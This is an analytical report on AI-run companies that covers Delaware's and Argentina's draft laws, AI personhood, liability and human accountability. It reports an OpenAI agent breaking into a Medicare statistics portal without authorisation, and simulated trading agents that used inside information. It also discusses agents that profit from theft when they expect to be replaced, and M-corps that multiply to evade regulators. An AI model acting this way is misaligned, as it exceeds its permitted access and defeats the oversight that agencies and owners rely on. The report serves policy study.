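Applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate their agent, and must describe their emergency measures. There is no time limit for a shutdown, and the agent does not have to reach a set level of reliability before it starts work. The committee judges whether the applicant understands the agent and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and stop it.

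If the agent were stopped, the company would continue, and its member would have to run it in person and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The heater company's member would have to make 40,000 decisions a day, so in practice they would have to close the company or keep a second agent ready. A creditor or a state official could ask a court to dissolve an AIC that goes without an agent for 30 days, lacks capital, breaks the law or strays from its purpose.

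The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chooses, would administer the trial. That person could immediately suspend a test or order a company's dissolution on reasonable suspicion of a violation. The company could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. Records the company gives the state would be exempt from public disclosure, though officials could share them with other agencies, grand juries and foreign regulators.

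### Whether a swarm is one "AI agent"

The heater company has forty agents, and the Delaware draft defines the manager as "the AI agent" the member has designated. A court could treat all forty as one software system, which the definition seems wide enough to allow, or it could treat one lead agent as the manager and the other thirty-nine as tools.

The choice matters most when a court decides what the company knew. If the forty agents are one system, that system has both the news of the changed part and the overheating reports, and a court would presume that the company knew about both. If only the lead agent is the manager, the customer has to argue that the lead could have learned the facts by asking, although it never did.

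The duty to sign a record of every action applies to the manager, so on the narrow reading the votes of X, Y and Z might need no signature. The presumption of intent covers acts that the agent directed "another person" to take, but in the draft an AI agent counts as a person only when it is the manager. A judge would probably treat X's vote as the lead agent's own act, carried out with a tool, but a defence lawyer could use the wording to argue otherwise.

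The swarm is better read as one agent, because otherwise an owner could limit what the company knows by appointing a manager that knows very little. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, so an owner could settle the question by describing all forty in that summary. The committee could also make this a condition of entry. A vague summary would do little to constrain the member, who may change the agent freely as long as the summary remains correct.

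### The heater fire under the draft

During the trial, an AIC could not have sold the heater to a householder, because it may test its business only with a "counterparty", and the definition excludes individuals. So suppose instead that a property company bought the heater for a house it rents out, and that the fire destroyed the $2 million house and injured the tenant. Individuals also cannot apply to join the trial, so the owner of the heater company would need a second company to be the AIC's member.

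Some of the draft's provisions govern the AIC as software and others as a company. They would help with different parts of the case.

| Provision | Section | Kind | After the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record of every action | 81-301 | Software | Shows who relisted the heater |
| Inputs and outputs kept for two years after the trial | 8001, 8010 | Software | Shows which agent had the overheating reports |
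| Ability to terminate the agent | 8005 | Software | Stops further relistings |
| Summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training | 81-205 | Software | May show whether the agents were meant to share complaints |
| Presumed knowledge and intent | 81-103 | Company law that depends on the software | Makes the company answer for facts its agents held |
| Minimum capital, which the member must top up | 81-102, 81-402 | Company law | Provides some money, perhaps a lot |
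| Shield for the member | 81-303 | Company law | Limits claims against the member |
| Dissolution by a court | 81-601 | Company law | Closes the company but does not compensate anyone |

The record-keeping would be thorough, but the draft does not require anyone to preserve the model. If the supplier had withdrawn the model by the time the case reached court, investigators could read the decision but could not run the model again to reproduce it.

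The duty to top up capital could be the most important part of the draft. Suppose *M* is $50,000 and the AIC has $100,000 in cash and no debts. It passes the arithmetical test on the day it relists the heater. After the fire it owes $2 million, so it needs assets of more than $2.05 million to pass again. Section 81-402 obliges the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, these sections require the member to contribute another $1.95 million, almost the entire loss.

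The drafters can hardly have intended that, since limited liability that ends whenever the company's debts exceed its assets would protect the member from very little. A court might decide that the duty covers ordinary trading losses but not a sudden claim for damages. The General Assembly should settle the point before passing the bill, because the amount the member could owe under the literal reading differs from the amount under the intended one by nearly the price of the house.

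The property company could also argue that a business with $100,000 whose products can each cause a $2 million fire never had enough capital for what it did. If so, the member would lose its extra protection, but the property company would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. Section 81-302 also leaves people liable for their own conduct, so whoever decided to skip the $15 reviews could face a negligence claim. But the AIC would normally have to cover the member's costs in such a lawsuit out of the same $100,000. The draft allows insurance but does not require it.

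The injured tenant is not a counterparty and may never have heard of the trial. But the draft gives Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "in connection with" an AIC's authorised transactions. The tenant's lawyer would probably argue that an injury claim falls outside this provision.

The draft has met political resistance, but legislators have not yet voted on it. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The proposal was still a draft on 19 November. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on it, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. It would then need the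 votes of three-fifths of each house, because it creates a tax and fees.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's plan sounded more radical when Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, announced it. El Cronista, a business newspaper, reported that he wanted to register companies formed by non-human agents and imagined 500 million AI agents working and paying taxes in a country of 50 million people. The newspaper pointed out that existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without persons behind it.

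The government's draft of 28 May 2026, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would not change that. Under article 1, a company would still need at least one person who contributes to it and shares its profits and losses. That person may be a human being or another company, so one automated company could own another, which Delaware's draft forbids. An AI agent could not own a company, because it is not a person.

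Article 14 creates the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company. A company of any type qualifies if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs neither employees nor other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

Argentina's definition covers different businesses from Delaware's because it depends on who does the work, not on who manages the company. Luna's shop in San Francisco could qualify in Delaware despite its human clerks, but neither the shop nor the café in Stockholm, which has baristas, could qualify in Argentina. The heater company is a borderline case there. It has no employees, but a technician certifies every repair, and a court might count the technician as a human resource even if another firm pays the wages.

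Under article 14, an automated company is liable, with its own assets, for harm that its algorithms or agents cause. Article 18 limits its members' losses to what they have promised to contribute. The heater company would owe the full $2 million but pay only $100,000. Article 3 lets a court hold the members or controllers liable if they used the company to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights, and the customer would not need to prove an intention to defraud. But courts must apply this exception narrowly, and it is not obvious that an owner who merely kept too little money in the company has frustrated anyone's rights.

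Article 14 has no rules for governing the AI as software, such as rules on logs, tests, shutdown or what an agent knows. The same draft has several such rules for DAOs, even though their code is usually more predictable than a language model. A DAO must register its program's address and hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the program), and must report a replacement within 30 days. It must identify everyone who holds a share, and at least one human must represent it. It must dissolve if its program can never run again. Under article 14, the heater company's owner could rewrite all forty prompts without having to tell anyone.

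Press reports have made the proposal sound bolder than its text. Under article 14, the legal person is still the company, but ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a news agency report in which experts warn of impunity, describes the proposal as giving legal personality to AI. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's company regulator, thought the media had attributed more to the bill than it contained, according to Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026). He would nevertheless give AI legal personality so that it could be regulated.

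The bill would replace a company law from 1972 and take effect 180 days after publication. Sturzenegger defended it before a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*), and it was still a bill on 27 September. A separate proposal in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados), has "human responsibility" in its title and also covers automated companies.

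## Whether AI-run companies should be legal persons

An AI-run company can be a legal person without any AI being one. If the owner of the heater company registers it, the company can own stock, sign contracts and appear in court, while X, Y and Z remain programs it uses. Much of the argument about "AI personhood" doesn't clearly separate the legal status of the company from that of the AI.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, describe two kinds of legal person. Natural persons, such as humans, have basic rights that the state must recognise and cannot abolish. The state creates corporate persons and can take away their rights. Alexander and Simon do not think current AI systems qualify as natural persons. The practical dispute is whether a company that no human manages should keep the usual corporate rights, including limited liability, which means its owner normally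 doesn't have to pay its debts.

### A target, a record and an address

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that AI-run companies should be legal persons. They write that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The company would have capital and a log of its activities, and its business partners would know where to complain. Both writers have a stake in the proposal, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the project with the state.

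Registration with limited liability helps the customer mainly when the owner is hard to find or has even less money than the company. If a known owner had never registered the heater company, the customer could sue that owner for the whole $2 million. With registration, the customer must instead sue the company, which may have $100,000. A state could also require the register and the log without limiting what the owner owes.

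Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the owner's protection from liability seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, TechSpot reports. The usual justification is that limited liability lets people invest in a business without watching its managers or risking their homes. This justification is weaker for an AIC, because its single owner chooses the agent and can change it.

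James Comer's congressional inquiry is partly about the same shield. He asked Delaware's governor about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. He also complained of a lack of transparency in a press release republished by Targeted News Service. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise a trial "in daylight", but Quinn points out that many of the companies' records would be closed to the public.

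Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also argue that a ban would fail because the business would move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. The heater company could move its agents to a foreign server in an afternoon, but it would still need a bank account and a way to deliver heaters, and a state can regulate both. The argument is stronger for a business that sells only data and takes payment in cryptocurrency. But if the owner of such a business wants to avoid supervision, they are also unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial.

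### Giving an AI something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who helped devise the A-corp, make a different argument, based on the AI's incentives. They compare people and a powerful AI with conflicting goals to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An AI without rights can lose everything at any moment, so it gains little from restraint. If it could hold property, make contracts and sue, it could profit from years of trade with people, which an attack would end.

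Suppose an agent can steal $100,000 once, after which nobody will deal with it, or earn $10,000 a month to spend on its own goals. If *q* is the chance each month that the arrangement lasts another month, honest work is worth

$10,000 / (1 − *q*)

This exceeds $100,000 only if *q* is above 0.9, meaning the agent expects the arrangement to last more than ten months. An agent that expects its owner to replace it after six months would gain more by stealing.

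So the rights have to last, and the agent has to be able to use the money. Neither is true at the heater company, where the owner can take the profits and replace Y at any time. A company's rights are also less secure than a human's. Alexander and Simon suggest that corporate personhood may suit bargains over money, but that an AI whose survival is at stake might cooperate reliably only if the state cannot withdraw its rights.

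Yet they also think this insecurity makes AI-run companies safe to allow. The state can dissolve the companies it creates, so it already has an off-switch for them. It would need a stronger justification to switch off an AI that was a natural person. Alexander and Simon think US law would usually allow a reversible suspension that preserved the system's weights and state, but might not allow deletion.

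The two arguments conflict, since agents have less reason to protect a company's future if officials can end it at will. A state could reduce the conflict by dissolving companies only for specified breaches of the law, so that agents could expect a law-abiding company to survive.

Dissolution is also a poor substitute for stopping the software. It ends a company's right to do business, but the owner could run the same forty agents for a new company the next day. It is also slow: if a court took 90 days to dissolve the heater company, the agents would make another 3.6 million decisions in that time unless someone suspended them.

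### Nobody to imprison

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that legal personhood makes sense only if someone can enforce real consequences when the legal person breaks its obligations. The law can ultimately reach identifiable humans behind an ordinary company, but it cannot jail an AI.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) develops this objection. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, given how their networks are built, and that even a conscious one would lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires. They think the growing use of AI swarms makes this problem worse. A separate part of the paper discusses AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps.

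In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports that Hoel and Aguirre expect an M-corp to break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a fraud would earn $500,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $2 million fine. The expected fine is $200,000, so the fraud would gain the company $300,000 on average. The managers of a human firm can make the same calculation, but they also have to consider the risk of going to prison.

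Legislators could make the fraud unprofitable by raising the fine above $5 million, but only if the company could pay such a fine. If it has $200,000, its expected fine is at most $20,000, however high the statutory fine is.

The objection is weaker when an M-corp has a known human owner, because a court can imprison an owner who ordered the fraud. It applies fully when the agents commit the fraud without the owner's knowledge, or when investigators cannot find the owner. An agent also has no bonus to gain from cheating, a common motive in human firms. That is only mildly reassuring, because the simulated trading teams that Onyame and colleagues tested used inside information in most runs even when no bonus was offered.

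### Companies that multiply

Hoel and Aguirre also describe thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator acts against one, the group files lawsuits, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one computer user pretends to be many. Here each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

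People already hide behind chains of shell companies, but a shell that does real business usually needs staff. Software could run a thousand such businesses at once. The cost of forming them would then depend mostly on the law. At the $1,000 a year that Delaware proposes to charge, a thousand companies would cost $1 million a year. If each also had to keep $50,000 of its own in cash, the group would need another $50 million. The cash requirement would work only if regulators checked that the group was not moving the same $50,000 from company to company before each inspection.

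Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, gave a similar warning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), which accepted Shawn Bayern's argument that an algorithm could control a company with no human in charge. LoPucki predicted that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish would help them most. States would find them hard to stop, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for their fees. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* adds that computer-run companies might respond less to public opinion and protests than human-run ones.

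LoPucki agrees with Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez that a ban would be very hard to enforce. But they expect registration to make an AI's conduct visible, whereas LoPucki feared that a company's name would let an algorithm trade without anyone realising it was an algorithm. Which is more likely depends on what the register contains. An entry that lists only a company name and a post office box would help conceal the algorithm. An entry that names the owner, identifies the manager as an AI and links to the company's signatures would provide much of the visibility that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want.

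### Too poor to be careful

Even an honest AI-run company may take too little care if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money to pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell, an economist and legal scholar, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the heater company has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million fire in a given year. A $30,000 testing system would cut this to 1%. The expected damage would fall by $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000, which is more than the system costs, so the company ought to buy it.

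But if the company has only $200,000, that is the most a fire can cost it. The system would reduce its own expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000, a saving of $8,000, so a company that considers only its own money will not buy it. In general, a company that must pay for every fire takes a precaution when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *A* > *c*

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a fire without and with the precaution, *A* is the company's assets or the loss, whichever is smaller, and *c* is the cost of the precaution. Here *A* would have to be more than $750,000.

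A negligence rule lowers that figure somewhat. If courts treat the testing system as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing even when a heater catches fire. Buying the system therefore removes the whole 5% risk to the company's assets rather than four-fifths of that risk, so a company with assets of more than $600,000 would buy it. A company with $200,000 in assets would still save only $10,000 on average.

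None of this is unique to AI, but an AI-run company can start with very little money because it may need no office or payroll, and its owner can divide it cheaply. A company with $2 million and ten product lines would have good reason to buy the testing system for each line. If the owner instead created ten companies, each with one product line and $200,000, none of them would buy it.

### Minimum capital, insurance or the owner's money

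Lawmakers could require the company to hold more money, require it to buy insurance, or make its owner pay. The table shows each rule applied to the same company, assuming the company is liable for every fire.

| Rule | Saving from the testing system | Worth buying for $30,000? | Paid to the customer after a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule, $200,000 in the company | $8,000 | No | $200,000 |
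| Minimum capital of $800,000 | $32,000 | Yes | $800,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, cheaper with the system | $80,000 | Yes | $2 million |
| Compulsory insurance, same price for everyone | Nothing | No | $2 million |
| Liable owner with at least $2 million | $80,000 | Yes | $2 million |
| Liable owner with $300,000 in total | $12,000 | No | $300,000 |

A minimum capital requirement is easy to check, but it would still leave the customer $1.2 million short. It is also hard to choose one figure for every business. A company that answers emails could manage with much less than $800,000, while if the testing system cost $60,000, even an $800,000 minimum would not make the heater company buy it. Delaware's draft partly allows for this by requiring enough capital for the type of business as well as a fixed minimum, but a court might not decide what was enough until after the fire.

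Compulsory insurance would pay the customer in full, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer verifies the company's precautions. If the premium is the same with or without the testing system, the company saves nothing by buying the system and has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. At an AI-run company, the insurer could check by putting fictitious defective heaters in the queue and raising the premium if the agents approve them. But insurers may refuse to cover many companies that run on the same model, since one flaw could cause claims at all of them. If no insurer will cover a company, compulsory insurance would in effect ban it from operating.

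Making the owner liable would remove the gap between the company's losses and the customer's, as long as the owner has enough money and a court can find them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reported that Argentina's bill required a human promoter with unlimited liability. This seems to conflict with the government's draft of 28 May, which limits the losses of an automated company's members to their promised contributions.

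Brensing (2026) would instead give advanced AI systems limited legal personhood through two tiers of companies. The AI systems would act through operating companies tied to a stated purpose. Under ordinary company law, a parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's debts, so the customer would benefit only if the law also required someone to keep the operating company adequately funded.

Compulsory insurance with inspections looks like the best of these rules for ordinary accidents, because it can compensate the customer even when the owner is poor. It is less useful against deliberate fraud, which insurers usually exclude, so putting the owner's own money at risk is a better deterrent there.

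### What bans on AI personhood cover

At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, according to Markovic. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects. Legislators evidently also had in mind campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and lakes.

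Such laws would stop a court from letting agent Y own a patent or sue its owner. They probably would not affect the heater company. If its owner registers an ordinary LLC and signs an agreement to follow the agents' decisions, the legal person is the LLC, and these states have always treated LLCs as persons. Hoel and Aguirre make the same point about M-corps. A Delaware AIC doing business in Idaho would be a harder case because of its name, but the legal person would still be the company, not its software.

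A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by also barring AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An owner could avoid this restriction by taking the title of manager and approving whatever the agents proposed. The owner would have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, while the agents would have real authority.

Polls on AI personhood leave the same gap. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 survey in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Someone could agree with the 77% and still not object to a company that software runs for a human owner.

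The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration has a separate principle for each issue. As quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, one rejects legal personhood for AI, and the other states that AI "must not be able to act as a liability shield". The second is the relevant one for Delaware's draft. A legislature concerned about liability shields would do better to regulate what owners owe than to declare that software is not a person.

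### What Hoel and Aguirre propose

Hoel and Aguirre would let a company register or do business only if at least one known person really controls it and answers for its conduct. They also want a national registry that gives each agent an identifier, like a licence plate, linked to a human supervisor. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar registry for A-corps.

They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Readable reasoning would help investigators, but it may not accurately reflect why an agent acted, and an M-corp's logs could contain millions or billions of documents. Shifting liability is more promising because it would give developers a reason to make their agents easier to investigate, even where no regulator can inspect them.

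The last proposal concerns the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. If its standards required banks to refuse M-corps, a company with no responsible human would lose access to most of the financial system, wherever it had registered. This is probably the best answer to the offshore argument, although it would be less effective against companies that use only cryptocurrency.

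Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. If the rule only required companies to name someone, one person could accept $50 a month from each of a thousand companies and never look at what any of them did.

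## A named human who answers for the organisation

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a known person who answers for its conduct. Someone who takes $50 a month to appear on a thousand company registers would formally meet that requirement. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, offers a stricter test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

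A company that published all its logs would be transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular would have to read them and its owner would not have to answer questions about them. A stop button does not provide accountability either, because pressing it does not oblige anyone to explain anything. Bovens treats accountability as only one form of control. It also requires that the actor could face consequences; otherwise, the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

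### What software can do in front of a regulator

Suppose a product safety regulator investigates the heater fire. The company's software can supply the records, and reruns can show which facts changed a decision. The regulator could even question agent Y.

Justifying the company's rules would be harder for the software. If the regulator asks why the company let two votes out of three decide each question, an agent could write a persuasive defence, but that would not establish why anyone chose the rule. Y would also answer only as long as its instructions told it to, and the owner can rewrite those instructions. Someone outside the software therefore has to be responsible for answering. That person also has to bear the consequences, because Y has nothing to lose.

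Bovens describes four ways for a forum to choose whom to question when many people contributed to a decision:

- **The organisation itself.** This is the simplest option, but a fine could take at most the heater company's $100,000, and the regulator would still need a person to explain the voting rule.
- **The person at the top**, who answers to outsiders and then questions subordinates. The owner could do this with logs and reruns.
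- **Any member, for everything.** This is usually unfair to people and would be pointless with agents.
- **Each member, for their own contribution.** Bovens considers this the fairest, but at the heater company it leads mostly to software.

The person at the top is therefore the most useful choice for an AI-run organisation. Bovens objects that the punishment may be out of proportion to what that person did, so the legal definition of the job matters.

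### The Medicare breach

A forum can't ask about something it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

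The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

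Each delay has a different remedy. Better software could shorten the first. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). The 29-day delay was a human choice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to report even partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The government was partly responsible for the last delay, though OpenAI could have telephoned.

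Most of Bovens' elements were present in the end. Kwon flew to Sydney, explained the company's conduct and took questions, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the forum had depended on the actor to disclose it.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. It has also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, one of which suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Prime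 Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor, and the agent did not reach patients' records. A similar delay after a worse breach could do much more damage.

The heater company could use a simple program to alert the owner and the regulator whenever two customers reported that the same model was overheating, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the reports were embarrassing. The owner would still have to answer the regulator's questions and explain any decision to turn the alerts off.

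### Four existing duties

Several bodies of law already make individuals answer for organisations, or require organisations to put individuals in charge of a risk.

| Rule | Conduct required | Sanction | Would it reach the heater company's owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Senior managers regime** (UK finance) | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in one's own area | Fine, public censure or a ban | No, because the company is not a financial firm |
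| **Responsible corporate officer** (US) | Prevent or correct violations that one has the power to stop | Under food and drug law, a fine or up to a year in prison for a first offence | Not for heaters, but it could if the company sold food |
| ***Caremark* duty** (Delaware) | Try in good faith to maintain a reporting system, and respond to its warnings | Damages, paid to the company | Possibly, if the owner is a director and the company is insolvent |
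| **EU AI Act** | Give human oversight of high-risk AI to competent people with authority | Fine on the company of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not for selling heaters, but the company might owe the duty if its agents hired staff |

The British regime for financial firms comes closest to providing a named human who answers for the organisation. Senior managers in banks, insurers and other financial firms need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows in advance whom to question if something goes wrong. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018. Many customers were unable to use their accounts after the move. An owner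 who accepted an agent's assurance that a heater was safe would be in a similar position to Abarca.

The American doctrine is harsher. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a warehouse of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said that he had delegated sanitation to others. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. The government did not have to prove that he intended or knew of the violation, but he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

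"I never saw this decision" would be a weak defence under *Park*. But US consumer product law generally allows prison only for people proved to have broken it knowingly and wilfully. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that they knew were catching fire. The heater company's owner, by contrast, did not know about the overheating.

The Delaware duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, or if they consciously ignore what it reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let shareholders of an ice cream maker sue its directors after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety. An organisation of forty agents with no rule for passing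 on complaints seems to have a similar gap, but directors owe the duty to the company, and a sole owner is unlikely to sue themselves. The duty would matter mainly if the $2 million claim bankrupted the company and a trustee sued the owner for the benefit of its creditors. Many LLC agreements also waive such duties.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing what an overseer needs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Selecting job applicants is a high-risk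 use but relisting heaters is not, so the Stockholm café might need an overseer for Mona's hiring but not for its egg orders. For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures in the table. The company pays the fine even if the overseer was careless.

None of these rules would clearly have made the heater company's owner answer for the relisting. The British model would be the easiest to extend, because the responsible person is named in advance and only has to take reasonable steps. Reviewing relistings at $15 each would probably count as a reasonable step.

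### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls one danger of this approach the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. An important valve had stuck open, but a light on their control panel had gone out, which suggested that the valve was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. An employee who approved heaters from a screen that showed "certified" would be in much the same position. The owner could point to that employee's approval, even though the employee never had access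 to the overheating reports.

A person paid to lend their name has the opposite problem, because they have formal power but never use it. In the late 1990s an English court disqualified John Vass, a Sark resident and director of more than 1,300 companies. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year, he could have given each company about an hour and a half a year. AI-run companies could revive the business of lending names, because a company with no human staff would still need to name a human.

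Even an honest overseer may be responsible for more decisions than anyone could read, but they can answer for the organisation without approving each one. Park did not inspect warehouses himself, and the regulator did not expect Abarca to check TSB's software line by line. The heater company's owner could similarly answer for the voting rule, the alerts and the sample of decisions that people review. But this is fair only if the owner has time to check that those controls work.

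### Conditions for a fair appointment

These cases suggest four minimum conditions. They resemble the conditions for deserving blame, because it is unfair to punish people for things they could not have learned about or changed.

The person needs *knowledge*, meaning access to the complaints, the logs and the results of tests, and enough understanding to interpret them.

The named person needs enough time to do the job. If the role takes at least two hours a day at the heater company, nobody can fill it properly at more than four such companies. Those hours have to include checking the controls as well as any approvals.

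The named human needs the power to stop the agents without first asking someone who profits from the sales. If the company sells around the clock, they need to be able to use that power at night too. They should also be able to change a dangerous rule, since otherwise they could only tolerate it or close the business.

Finally, they need the *freedom to refuse*. An employee who would lose their job for turning down the appointment, or for blocking a profitable sale, has not really accepted responsibility. Anyone who resigns should be able to tell the regulator why, and the company should not be allowed to operate for long without a successor.

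If an appointment fails any of these conditions, the person who made it should answer, so an owner would gain nothing by appointing someone powerless. A sole owner could not escape by pleading ignorance, because they can give themselves access to the records and make time to read them. The conditions do not ensure that the named person can pay for a house, so the company would still need insurance or enough capital.

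### Tying every agent to a legal person

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed in November 2026, would build part of this arrangement into software. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A registry links each AI system to an identified legal person. The public record contains no names, but the registrar holds the identity and can refuse new registrations from someone whose earlier agents lost their authority.
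2. That person writes the agent's legal limits in ordinary language, paired with code wherever a rule is precise enough.
3. A separate program, the "legal interlock", checks each act that the limits cover before it takes effect. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a responsible person, or forward it to a system that holds the agent's current legal status.
4. The agent shows other companies signed proof of its authority. Any sub-agent it starts has no more authority than it has, and the record of what the sub-agent did remains after it shuts down.
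5. If the agent's authority ends, so does that of its sub-agents, and other companies' interlocks refuse to deal with them.

AULA proposes to deal with the shortage of time by having people make their judgements in advance. Someone who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares is responsible for the trades that follow, even those made while they are asleep. This works well for a spending limit but less well for the heater, because an interlock that enforced only the company's existing policy would have accepted the checking agents' answers and allowed the sale.

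Some evidence suggests that rules outside a model can help. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a test by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino of a rule-based layer for AI systems that advise public officials. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved all four models tested. But those systems answered single questions, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino exclude agents from their recommendations. Simulations of AULA itself were still running when the proposal appeared.

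Referring difficult cases to a person could also leave that person short of time again. If the interlock referred 1% of the heater company's 40,000 daily decisions, the owner would receive 400 a day, twice as many as one person can read. Ending an agent's authority does not take effect everywhere at once, because a company that has not been told can rely on the old proof until it expires. If the proof lasts an hour, the heater company's agents could make about 1,670 more decisions in that time.

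AULA alone would probably not have protected the Medicare portal. Its registry lets an organisation turn away agents that cannot prove their authority, but OpenAI's agent got in through a security flaw, without needing permission. An interlock at OpenAI might have blocked the attempt if someone had written a suitable rule and the agent had been unable to get around it.

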